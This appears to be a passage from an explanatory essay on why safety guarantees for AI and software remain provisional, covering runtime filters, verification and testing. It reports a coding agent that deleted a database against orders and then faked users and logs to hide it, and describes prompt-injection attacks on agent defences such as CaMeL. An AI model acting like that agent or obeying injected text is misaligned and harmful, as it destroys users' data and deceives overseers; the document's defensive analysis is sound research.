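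When a system has a limited number of situations, a computer can work out the safe set and build the filter, which is called a shield. For example, a robot on a grid uses one unit of charge per square and must never run out of power away from its charger. The computer first marks every situation in which the robot is stranded with an empty battery. It then marks every situation in which each available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this step until there is nothing left to mark. Being five squares from the charger with four units left is therefore marked, even though the robot hasn't run out of power yet. In every unmarked situation at least one action is safe, and the shield blocks the others. This method is hard to apply to larger systems because the number of situations grows very quickly with the number of quantities the computer has to track.

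Aircraft designers have used the general pattern for decades. The Boeing 777's flight control software has a sophisticated primary controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, report that guidance and research on AI in aviation, nuclear power and space now favour an independent check on a learned component's actions. They work for a company that builds such systems. They note that their sources range from research papers to a proposed regulation, so an independent check is not yet a common legal standard.

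### A robot that brakes exactly as proved

Suppose a neural network drives a delivery robot along a hospital corridor at up to 2 metres per second. A filter measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and applies the brakes when that distance gets too short. The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. From full speed, it needs

- 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m before the brakes respond, and
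- 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m to stop after that,

so 1.4 m in total. The engineers add a margin of 0.5 m, and the filter brakes at 1.9 m.

The margin has to cover the 0.2 m the robot can travel between the filter's checks, which happen ten times a second, and the sensor's error of up to 0.1 m. At the last check before braking, the sensor read more than 1.9 m, so the true distance was more than 1.8 m. At the next check, it is more than 1.6 m. The robot needs only 1.4 m to stop, so it stops at least 0.2 m from the person. The engineers have proved that the robot never hits a stationary person who was more than 1.9 m away when the sensor first detected them, whatever the network does.

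Then somebody mops the floor. On the wet surface the brakes manage only 1 metre per second squared, and the stopping distance becomes

0.4 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 2.4 m.

The filter brakes at 1.9 m, as before. The robot travels 0.4 m before the brakes respond, can't stop in the remaining 1.5 m, and hits the person at 1 metre per second. The filter overrode the network at the distance the engineers had calculated, and their calculation contains no mistake, but the proof assumed a braking rate that the floor didn't allow. Guarantees of this kind remain provisional because they depend on such assumptions.

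The engineers could assume that the floor is always wet, but the filter would then have to brake at 2.9 m even when the floor is dry. Or they could keep braking at 1.9 m and limit the robot to a little under 1.5 metres per second, about a quarter slower. If they also want to cover people who walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, they have to add 3.3 m to the 2.9 m, because stopping on a wet floor takes 2.2 seconds. A robot that brakes whenever someone is within about 6 m would hardly move in a busy corridor.

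Full braking is also a crude response. A control barrier function lets the filter intervene gradually. For this robot it could be

h = distance to the obstacle − stopping distance.

As long as h is not negative, the robot can still stop in time. The filter requires that h never shrink faster than, say, 50% of its current value per second. Under that rule, h can approach zero but can't go below it. At each moment the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed. Far from any obstacle it changes nothing, and near one it slows the robot smoothly. The engineers have to prove that a permitted command always exists, which is true here because the robot can always brake. On the wet floor this filter would fail as well, since it would calculate h from the wrong stopping distance.

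### Constraints inside the network

A designer can also build a property into the network itself. The easiest to build in is a limit on the output. If z is the last number the robot's network computes, the system can use

speed command = 2 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

which always lies between 0 and 2, whatever z is. The limit holds for every possible set of weights, so it survives retraining. It applies to the command and not to the robot, which could still go faster than 2 metres per second down a ramp.

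Monotone networks are only slightly harder to build. Suppose the braking force must never decrease when an obstacle gets closer. If a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights that are zero or positive, and then applies a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, its output can't fall when an input rises. The same is true of a network made of layers of such neurons. So the designer uses the obstacle's closeness as an input and allows no negative weights. A network built this way could not have had the monotonicity violations that verifiers found in the 2026 competition.

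A network of ReLU neurons with no negative weights between them can represent only functions whose slope stays the same or increases as the input grows, so it can't represent a braking force that rises and then levels off. More elaborate monotone designs avoid this problem, but every constraint of this type excludes some functions, and the best one may be among them.

Most properties don't correspond to a simple restriction on weights. For these, developers can train the network until a proof succeeds. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a tiny network for a car. The network takes an object's relative speed v and direction θ and scores two actions, "report" and "ignore". The property is that "report" must score higher for every v from 0 to 5 and every θ from 0.5 to 2.5, which covers objects in front of the car that are not moving away. With its starting weights, the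 network violates this property at v = 4 and θ = 1, where "report" scores 1.5 and "ignore" scores 5.25.

The method computes interval bounds for all the inputs at once. "Report" scores at least −4.25 and "ignore" at most 7.625, so "ignore" could be ahead by at most 11.875. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this worst case, along with the usual errors on examples. Part of the 11.875 comes from loose bounds, so the method also splits the range of inputs. Halving the range of each input lowers the worst case to 9.125 before any weight has changed. In the example, the worst case reached zero after 11 rounds of training, with the inputs split into 76 regions, so the bounds themselves proved the property.

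Lin and colleagues also applied the method to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance data and report no more than a mild loss of accuracy. The developer gets a proof only if the worst case reaches zero, which the method doesn't guarantee. That proof is an ordinary network proof, with the same limits as any other.

### Untrusted generators and trusted checkers

A designer can also build a whole system around output certificates, so that an opaque component produces answers and the system uses only those that pass a simple, trustworthy check. The check must also meet Anderson's conditions, because even a perfect checker is useless if the system also acts on answers the checker rejected.

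With proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, a program comes with a proof that the computer checks before running it, so the user doesn't have to trust the supplier. Schneider points out that no monitor is needed after this check, because the proof covers all the program's possible runs. People originally had to write these proofs by hand, but compilers can now produce them for some policies.

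Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues applied a similar idea to learned systems in 2024. They call a model self-proving if it can convince a fixed verifier that its answers are correct. They trained a small transformer to find greatest common divisors and to supply two extra numbers as evidence. For 12 and 16, the answer is 4 and the extra numbers could be −1 and 1. The verifier confirms that 4 divides both 12 and 16, and that

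(−1 × 12) + (1 × 16) = 4.

Any number that divides both 12 and 16 must also divide the left side of this equation, and therefore 4, so no common divisor can be larger than 4. The verifier doesn't have to search for the divisor or examine the transformer. If the transformer gives a wrong answer, no pair of numbers will make the check succeed. The transformer may often fail to answer, and only testing can show how often.

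AI systems also write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs that solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

A sceptic can accept these proofs without trusting AlphaProof, but does need to trust Lean's checker, confirm that each proof adds no axioms of its own, and compare the few lines that state the problem in Lean with the original. That comparison is fairly easy for an Olympiad problem because the problem has one agreed meaning, which is rarely true of the requirements behind a safety specification.

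When an AI writes proofs about software, somebody still has to choose which properties to prove. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error, for example, doesn't show that the program computes the right answers.

### Permissions and data flow for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email, a database or a command line. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a database when no changes were allowed, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion. A permission check outside the model could have refused the deletion command, whatever the model's reasons were.

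Attackers can also cause such actions by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent will read (indirect prompt injection). Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that training can't reliably prevent this because the model receives the user's instructions and the attacker's text as one stream of tokens, with no unforgeable label showing where each part came from. They also state as a theorem that any boundary a model learns from content alone can be crossed, but their proof sketch comes close to assuming the conclusion. Training may make attacks rarer, but nobody knows how to get a guarantee from it, whether or not the theorem holds.

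Their alternative is a gate made of ordinary code rather than a language model. The model chooses from a fixed list of action types, and the gate allows or denies each proposed action based on who the user is and what the policy permits. They prove that no output from the model can cause a forbidden action, provided that the gate works correctly and every action passes through it. The guarantee doesn't rule out harm from permitted actions. For example, a user who is allowed to send emails can still have the agent write a cruel one.

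Simple permissions are often too coarse. An assistant has to be able to send emails, so a rule against sending them is no use, but it should not send one because an attacker's web page asked for it. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, addresses this by controlling where data can go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. For "send Bob a message about the 3 pm meeting", the plan might read a channel's messages, extract Bob's address from them, and send the message to that address.
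2. A quarantined language model reads the untrusted text and extracts the address. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and it checks a security policy before every tool call.

If someone hides the instruction "forward all files to me" in the channel, the privileged model never receives it, so the plan contains no such step. The attacker may still fool the quarantined model into extracting the wrong address. A policy can prevent this by blocking messages to addresses from untrusted sources, but it would also block the legitimate version of this request until the user approved the address.

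The guarantee can disappear when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system with a database agent, a notification agent and an orchestrator that gives them instructions. Each agent had its own copy of CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted text in the database asking for the data to be emailed to an outside address. The orchestrator correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but pasted it into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treats everything from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its privileged model read the attacker's text and added the email to its plan.

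Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when five models were each tested on 949 attacked tasks.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
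| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 got a perfect score with no protection at all, so the table alone can't show why multi-CaMeL is better than a well-trained model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a stronger attack might well succeed against unprotected GPT-5.5. With multi-CaMeL, there is an argument that no text from a tool can add a step to the plan. But untrusted data can still affect which of the planned branches the system takes. The tests also ran without security policies, so nothing would have stopped a false address from ending up in a legitimate email.

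Other designs extend the same approach. *SPA* (2026) deals with agents that keep data between requests, where an injection on Monday could take effect on Friday. It attaches labels to saved data and keeps them across requests. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the agent calls any tool, so it can enforce a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed", which a monitor that only halts programs cannot enforce. Because the plan shows all possible runs in advance, the checker can reject a plan that might leave a ticket open and send the model a counterexample to help it write a better one. The checker treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

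Some rules can only be checked with a view of the whole system. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents with a shared budget of $100,000. One proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, so separate checks could approve both, for a total of $105,000. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose changes, and a central component with access to all the accounts accepts a change only if every stated rule still holds. The proof covers any proposal, including one from a hijacked agent, but the system will also enforce a rule that somebody has written incorrectly.

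### What enforcement costs

Blocking actions usually makes a system less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

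Estimates of how much CaMeL's protection reduces performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for such attacks, as comparable to that of other systems. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL's code had to be adapted to SecureClaw's test set-up, which may account for part of the difference.

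Some of the loss is unavoidable. CaMeL's privileged model has to write the plan before the data is read, so it struggles when the right next step depends on the data. "Do whatever my manager's email asks" is a reasonable request, but an agent that carries it out is following instructions from an email, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks that change as they go along. With no defence, GPT-4o completed about half of them under attack, and adding any of the tested defences sharply reduced that figure.

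Filters also need a precise rule because, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, a guard can correct only the errors it can recognise. "Never spend more than $100,000" is easy to check, but nobody can write equally simple code for "never send a manipulative email". Developers usually leave such properties to classifiers, which are themselves learned systems. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) simulated a purchasing agent and found no violations of its hard limits when the rules were exact. When some rules were faulty or some checks failed, the number of violations depended on how often those errors occurred.

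Many filters rely on another learned component in their sensors. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The plan is fixed in advance and can include a step such as "if there is a cookie banner, close it". An attacker can't add steps, but can draw a fake banner that gets the agent to click in the wrong place. The researchers had several models cross-check the screen's contents, but an attack that altered the pixels still got past all of them.

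The hospital robot has the same difficulty if its filter uses a camera and a neural network to find people. The proof about stopping distances starts from a measured distance to the person, and there is no measurement if the network misses them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of guards, with a simpler or different guard behind each one that uses AI for perception, and conventionally engineered guards at the end. For the robot, the last layer could be a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object of any kind. The scanner needs no learned component because it doesn't have to distinguish people from other objects, but the robot will therefore also brake for things like laundry carts.

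## Why an enforced property can still be only provisionally proven

A mechanism enforces a property by what it does in the running system, whereas a proof gives people reasons to believe that the property holds. For example, a steel latch keeps a lift's doors shut between floors, and an inspector who has read the drawings and tried the latch has reason to believe the doors will stay shut. If the latch wears through overnight, the doors become dangerous, but her reasons stay the same until she checks again.

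During a 1989 dispute about program verification, the computer scientists John Dobson and Brian Randell distinguished the reasons something is so from the typically weaker reasons people have for believing it, according to Barwise (1989) in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Enforcement and proof can therefore vary independently. In the table, "enforces" means that the mechanism actually blocks every violation, and "proof" means a valid proof about a model of the system.

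| | Someone has a proof | Nobody has a proof |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism enforces the property | seL4 in a verified configuration, on hardware that works as the proof assumes | seL4 in an unverified configuration whose code happens to contain no errors |
| The mechanism does not enforce the property | a private training method whose code added much less noise than the proof required | supposedly isolated AI agents that were communicating |

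The seL4 kernel comes in many configurations, and its developers don't have every proof for every one. Paulson reports that they test the unverified ones. If the code in such a configuration has no errors, it keeps programs apart just as well as verified code would. A proof would give people a better reason to rely on the kernel without changing how it works.

The isolated agents belonged to OpenAI. An investigation published by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had been communicating (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). If OpenAI had an unpublished proof of isolation, the case belongs one cell to the left.

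A system's column is much easier to determine than its row, because anyone can look up a published proof, but people have to infer from evidence whether the mechanism works. Until somebody audited the training method, a reader of the paper would have put it in the top left cell.

### What the guarantee needs

Suppose a company says that its system will not cause a certain harm, because a mechanism blocks a certain bad event. Even with a valid proof about the mechanism, the company needs four more things to be true:

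1. Every action that could cause the bad event passes through the mechanism.
2. The mechanism's code and hardware do what the design requires.
3. The specification captures the harm, so blocking the specified event prevents the harm.
4. The environment behaves as the proof assumes.

The company can prove some of this, as the seL4 developers did when they verified the compiler's output for some processors. But that proof relies on a model of the processor, and only observation can show whether a real chip behaves like the model. More proofs can cover lower levels of the system, but no proof can establish that the description it starts from fits a physical object. seL4's developers write that some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world will always remain and people have to validate it by other means.

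So at least some of the evidence is empirical, and later observations can overturn it. When they do, the unconditional claim is no longer proven, though the conditional one still is. The wet hospital floor showed that the robot's environment didn't match the assumptions, but the theorem about stopping distances is still true. Similarly, a network that rounds differently from its verified copy violates the assumption about implementation, and a chatbot that gives harmful advice while avoiding every word on a list violates the one about the specification.

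A false assumption doesn't necessarily lead to harm. The robot can cross a wet corridor safely if nobody is in it. But the hospital has lost its reason for confidence and may not know it, because the proof doesn't include a way to detect that an assumption has failed.

Unlike the other assumptions, the one about the specification can be false even when the mechanism enforces the specified property perfectly. In that case, the company is wrong to think that this property prevents the harm.

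### Two early attacks on program verification

Critics raised much of this before anyone tried to verify a neural network. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after other mathematicians have read the proof, put it in their own words, generalised it and used it, not because a chain of formal steps exists. This process takes time and often turns up errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later.

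De Millo and colleagues thought that nothing similar could happen to proofs about programs. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification that nobody would want to read. They also predicted that a verifier given a complex real program would never output "VERIFIED".

seL4 shows that this prediction was wrong. Nobody has to read its proofs line by line, because the proof software checks them. People have to trust only a very small part of that software, and a separate, simpler program can check the proofs again. The social process that De Millo and colleagues thought essential still takes place, but experts can now focus it on the specification and the assumptions, which a computer can't check and which are much shorter than the proofs.

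Their other objections have held up better. They pointed out that requirements start out informal while a program is formal, so the step between them must be informal, and no proof can cover it. They also argued that checking a program against its specification is worthwhile only if the two were derived independently. But in real projects, when a program fails, developers change either the program or the specification to match the other. The same worry applies when one language model writes a program, its specification and the proof that connects them.

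Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* in the same journal. Looking back, he credits the paper with excellent observations but says it reached some wrong conclusions. His main objection is that it set sensible engineers who ignore verification against the most naive believers in it, though he concedes that there were quite a few such believers. Lipton (2019) reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when an editor later chose the paper for a collection of classics, one of the editor's colleagues made the same accusation.

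Fetzer made a more radical attack in 1988, when he argued that no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do. In *Program verification*, he based this argument on a distinction between algorithms, which are logical structures that people can verify by deduction, and programs, which are only causal models of those structures.

Ten computer scientists replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, because verification researchers did not promise absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had promised just that. He restated his position by distinguishing absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification,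 which applies to them but isn't conclusive.

The dispute centres on a 1969 passage in which Hoare wrote that all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment" can in principle be deduced from its text. Barwise, a logician who tried to calm the quarrel, quoted the passage without those four words, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point this out. Barwise answered that "environment" has two meanings. If it means the actual computer and its surroundings, Fetzer is right that no deduction can settle what will happen. If it means a mathematical description of them, the consequences can be deduced, but the result is only as useful as the description is accurate. The first reading corresponds closely to the unconditional claim, and the second to the conditional one.

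Barwise thought program verification was applied mathematics, with the same limits as any other kind. He thought Fetzer was too pessimistic because models of computers are unusually good. Other critics of Fetzer similarly argued that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function it stands for, but comes close enough to allow very accurate predictions. Barwise was much less hopeful about modelling a computer's surroundings. He wrote that modelling the solar system is easy compared with modelling a user, which might need to include her beliefs about the program, her wishes and how well she handles a mouse. Proofs about a chatbot would face the same difficulty.

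Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that no running program can ever be verified. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", then every program meets it, including one that runs on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. But this specification rules out no behavior, and only for that reason can we be certain that the machine meets it.

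### The seL4 developers' assumptions

seL4's developers acknowledge that one of their listed assumptions is false. Their proof of confidentiality, meaning that the kernel does not let secrets leak from one program to another, assumes that their hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. Real processors have channels that the model omits, such as timing, where one program may learn something about another from how long an operation takes.

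The theorem is still valid, but it doesn't imply that this computer leaks no secrets. The developers therefore claim confidentiality only for the channels in their model. This is a reasonable way to handle an assumption that nobody can make true, provided users notice the restriction.

Another assumption concerns virtual memory, a hardware feature that kernels use to keep programs out of each other's data. Virtual memory can also change how the kernel reads its own memory, but the proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. To justify this assumption, the developers proved that the kernel meets a set of conditions. Their proof software can't check whether the set includes every condition that matters, and the developers say plainly that readers have to trust them on this point.

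Some assumptions are about ways to bypass the mechanism. A program on seL4 can reach memory only as the kernel permits, but some devices, such as many network cards, can write to memory directly. If the software that controls such a device is faulty, the device could overwrite the kernel and remove its protection, even if the kernel's code contained no error. The developers say this software must be verified separately for the proof to apply to the whole system.

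### Bugs in verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, usually to keep copies of the same data. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three that had machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs:

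- 11 in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk;
- 3 in the verification tools;
- 2 in the specifications.

They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they looked specifically for them during more than eight months of work. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked very well on the code they covered.

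Most of the 16 bugs came from false assumptions. One assumption in Verdi's server code was that the operating system would return a client's whole message in a single read. Messages can arrive in pieces, and the server crashed when it tried to interpret the first piece.

Chapar's proof was meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. If one user posts a request and another posts a reply, a third user who has read the reply should also be able to read the request. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers sent messages by a method that can deliver the same message twice. Fonseca and colleagues sent a second copy of an old message, and it overwrote the request. The third user could then read the reply but not the request.

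Other bugs affected what the proof could guarantee. Two faults in IronFleet's tools could make them accept incorrect programs. IronFleet's specification also didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could cause the same action to happen twice without contradicting any theorem.

Fonseca and colleagues studied three research prototypes. They focused on the source code and the specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere in the trusted base, and they did not examine the operating system or the hardware. The bugs they found were in components, typically only a few hundred lines long, at the edge of the verified code.

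### A privacy guarantee that an audit refuted

A training method is differentially private if someone who studies the finished model can hardly tell whether any particular example was in the training data. A number ε limits how well anyone can tell. Any attack will say "it was in the data" at most about e^ε times as often when the example was there as when it wasn't.

In 2022 Timothy Stevens and colleagues published a method called backpropagation clipping and its code. On a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, it produced networks that were 98.9% accurate with a stated ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

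In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues tested the guarantee by attacking it. They took an image of a digit, gave it a wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They then trained 100,000 networks on the ordinary data and another 100,000 on the same data plus this image. They measured each network's error on the image and guessed that the image had been in the training data if the error was below a threshold.

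The attack correctly identified 4,922 of the networks that had trained on the image and wrongly flagged 174 that hadn't. If the claimed ε of 0.21 were correct, e^ε would be about 1.23, so 174 false identifications should come with at most about 216 correct ones. After allowing very generously for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε is above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value.

The cause was a small error in the code. At each step of training, every example in a batch pushes the network's weights in some direction. To hide individual examples, the method clips each push, which means that it shrinks any push larger than a fixed limit. It then adds random noise in proportion to the most that one example can contribute. The batches contained 4,096 examples, and the code averaged the pushes by dividing each one by 4,096. The developers set the noise as if the clipping came before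 the division, but it came after. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) gives formulas for the two orders, which in simplified form are

- intended: clip(g) / 4,096
- actual: clip(g / 4,096)

where g is one example's push. Suppose the limit is 1 and an unusual example has a push of size 4,000. In the intended order, clipping reduces it to 1, and the example contributes about 0.0002. In the actual order, the division reduces it to about 0.98, which is below the limit, so clipping does nothing and the example contributes all of it. The code added enough noise to hide a contribution of 0.0002. The noise was too small by a factor of 4,096.

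The published theory required more noise, and the audit does not contradict it. Stevens and colleagues accepted the audit's result and began increasing the noise to match the theory, which makes the networks considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar earlier mistakes. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) calls the standard private training method notoriously difficult to implement correctly.

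Differential privacy isn't a safety property in the strict sense, since it compares training with and without an example. Tramèr and colleagues planted only one image, so they could score only one guess per network and had to train many networks. Even so, 1,000 would have been enough to reject the claimed value with 99% confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues note that finding no leak with their image wouldn't have confirmed the guarantee, because the guarantee covers every possible image. Audits also vary in sensitivity. When *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* tested the same kind of error, an earlier auditing method detected it only where the claimed ε was small, while the paper's new method detected it in every setting.

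### Three objections

One could object that the word "provisional" tells us nothing, because all knowledge of the physical world is provisional. Paulson quotes Bertrand Russell's story of the man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. We have no absolute guarantee that tomorrow will resemble today, for robots or anything else.

But the chicken had only a record of past meals, whereas the hospital's engineers have a proof and a list of its assumptions. One of these is the robot's braking rate, which they can measure on a wet floor before the robot goes near one. Calling the robot's safety "provisionally proven" means that the reasoning is valid and that certain observations would defeat the conclusion, neither of which "uncertain" conveys. The objection has some force when the assumptions are extremely secure. Airline passengers, for example, don't need a warning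 that the laws of motion might change during the flight. The robot's assumptions are less secure, because wet floors and cameras that miss people are common.

A valid conditional proof is not itself provisional, since nothing that happens in a corridor can refute a theorem about stopping distances. But to decide whether to let the robot in, the hospital needs the statement without the "if", and that statement is provisional because it depends on the floor being as the proof assumes. An engineer who asserts only the conditional avoids being wrong about the floor, but she doesn't give the hospital the statement it needs.

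People can be wrong about whether a proof is valid, as Kempe was. Machine checking makes this much rarer, though the faults in IronFleet's tools show that it can still happen. Such an error is in one way worse than a false assumption, because it leaves even the conditional claim unproven.

The last objection is that a short list of assumptions is no better than a long one, because a single false assumption can be enough to defeat a guarantee. Length matters when the assumptions are comparable. If each has an independent 1% chance of being false, the probability that all of them hold is about 90% for ten assumptions and less than 0.01% for a thousand. But replacing a thousand statements about components with "the hardware works" shortens the list without making the system any safer.

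A good list of assumptions is useful mainly for deciding where to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test the interfaces around the verified code rather than the code itself, and these tools automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. They designed the tools after finding the bugs, so this figure can't be used to predict how many unknown bugs the tools would catch. Still, thoroughly testing a few hundred lines of code is far more practical than testing tens of thousands.

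A list of assumptions can also mislead if it covers too little. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many of the worst recent failures involved unexpected interactions between components that each met their requirements. They say this often happens because people draw the system's boundary too narrowly. A separate list for each component could be accurate and still omit the interaction that causes the accident.

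A short list may also make people overconfident. De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that something is provably right tend to remove the safeguards they built in when they were less sure, so any failure is massive. Their example was Euclid, a programming language for verified programs. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors, reasoning that verified programs shouldn't have any.

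Sterling proves that his design for AI agents never breaks its stated rules. But he warns that real software has bugs, and recommends surrounding each agent with a separate layer that watches for the behaviour his proof rules out.

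## What passing tests and surviving attacks can show

Tests supply much of the evidence for a proof's assumptions. Most learned systems have no proof, so people judge them almost entirely by tests. The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on how the testers chose what to try.

In representative testing, testers draw situations at random from those the system will meet in use, so they can use the results to estimate how often it will fail in use. In adversarial testing, they search for situations that make the system fail, so the results don't support such an estimate. Suppose an engineer tries 50 times to make the hospital robot hit a dummy and succeeds 40 times. Her attempts weren't a sample of ordinary deliveries, so this doesn't show that the robot hits people on 80% of its deliveries. For the same reason, 50 unsuccessful attempts wouldn't establish an upper limit on its collision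 rate.

Many AI benchmarks are fixed lists of tasks that somebody thought worth checking. They are neither a sample of real use nor a search for failures, so a score of 99% doesn't mean that the system fails on 1% of real tasks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) judge that tests based mainly on accuracy, variety of inputs or coverage of a network's neurons give limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

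### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

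p ≈ 3/n.

If the robot makes 300 deliveries without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate is about 1% per delivery. One collision in those 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to about 2.1%. The estimate is therefore still usable after a single failure, but if the engineers fix the fault that caused it, they have a new system and must start the count again.

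Testing alone can't practically show that a system meets very high safety targets. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. With an average flight of 90 minutes, that means at most about one failure in 10⁹ hours. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3 × 10⁹ test hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft some 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night 340 years.

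Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this argument. Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. The combination is extremely reliable if the versions fail independently, but showing that they do would again take an infeasible amount of testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice and the rate at which failures become rarer during development. They concluded that even all of this evidence combined could not support such a strong claim about complex software.

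Bloomfield and Rushby use a rule of thumb from Littlewood and Strigini's paper that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%. More generally, if every failure rate is considered equally likely beforehand, the chance of m more hours without a failure is n/(n + m). So even 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing, about 115,000 years, would leave a 50% chance of a failure in the next 10⁹ hours.

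Cars are only somewhat easier to test. American roads have slightly more than 10 deaths per billion miles, so to show that a self-driving car does as well, a company would need to drive it almost 300 million miles without a death. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may reasonably expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than today's roads, and showing that would take tens or hundreds of billions of miles.

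Testing can be enough for modest targets. About 3,000 hours without a failure support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 hours, provided the hours are a random sample of use. The testers have to know how often each kind of situation comes up, reproduce the real surroundings accurately, and recognise every failure. They also need reason to think the future will resemble the test. For example, a program that slowly fills its memory could pass every 1,000-hour test and always fail after 2,000 hours.

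### Trials that resemble one another

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the robot makes all 300 deliveries on one dry day, they count as only one trial of how it handles floor conditions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

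*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches a stranger result. If an assessor has little other evidence and wants to be cautious, more clean trials can make her *less* confident. A simplified example shows how. Suppose she is considering two possibilities:

- The system fails once in 10,000 trials, independently, which she would accept.
- It fails once in 1,000 trials, which she would not accept, but successes and failures come in streaks so long that the whole test falls within one streak.

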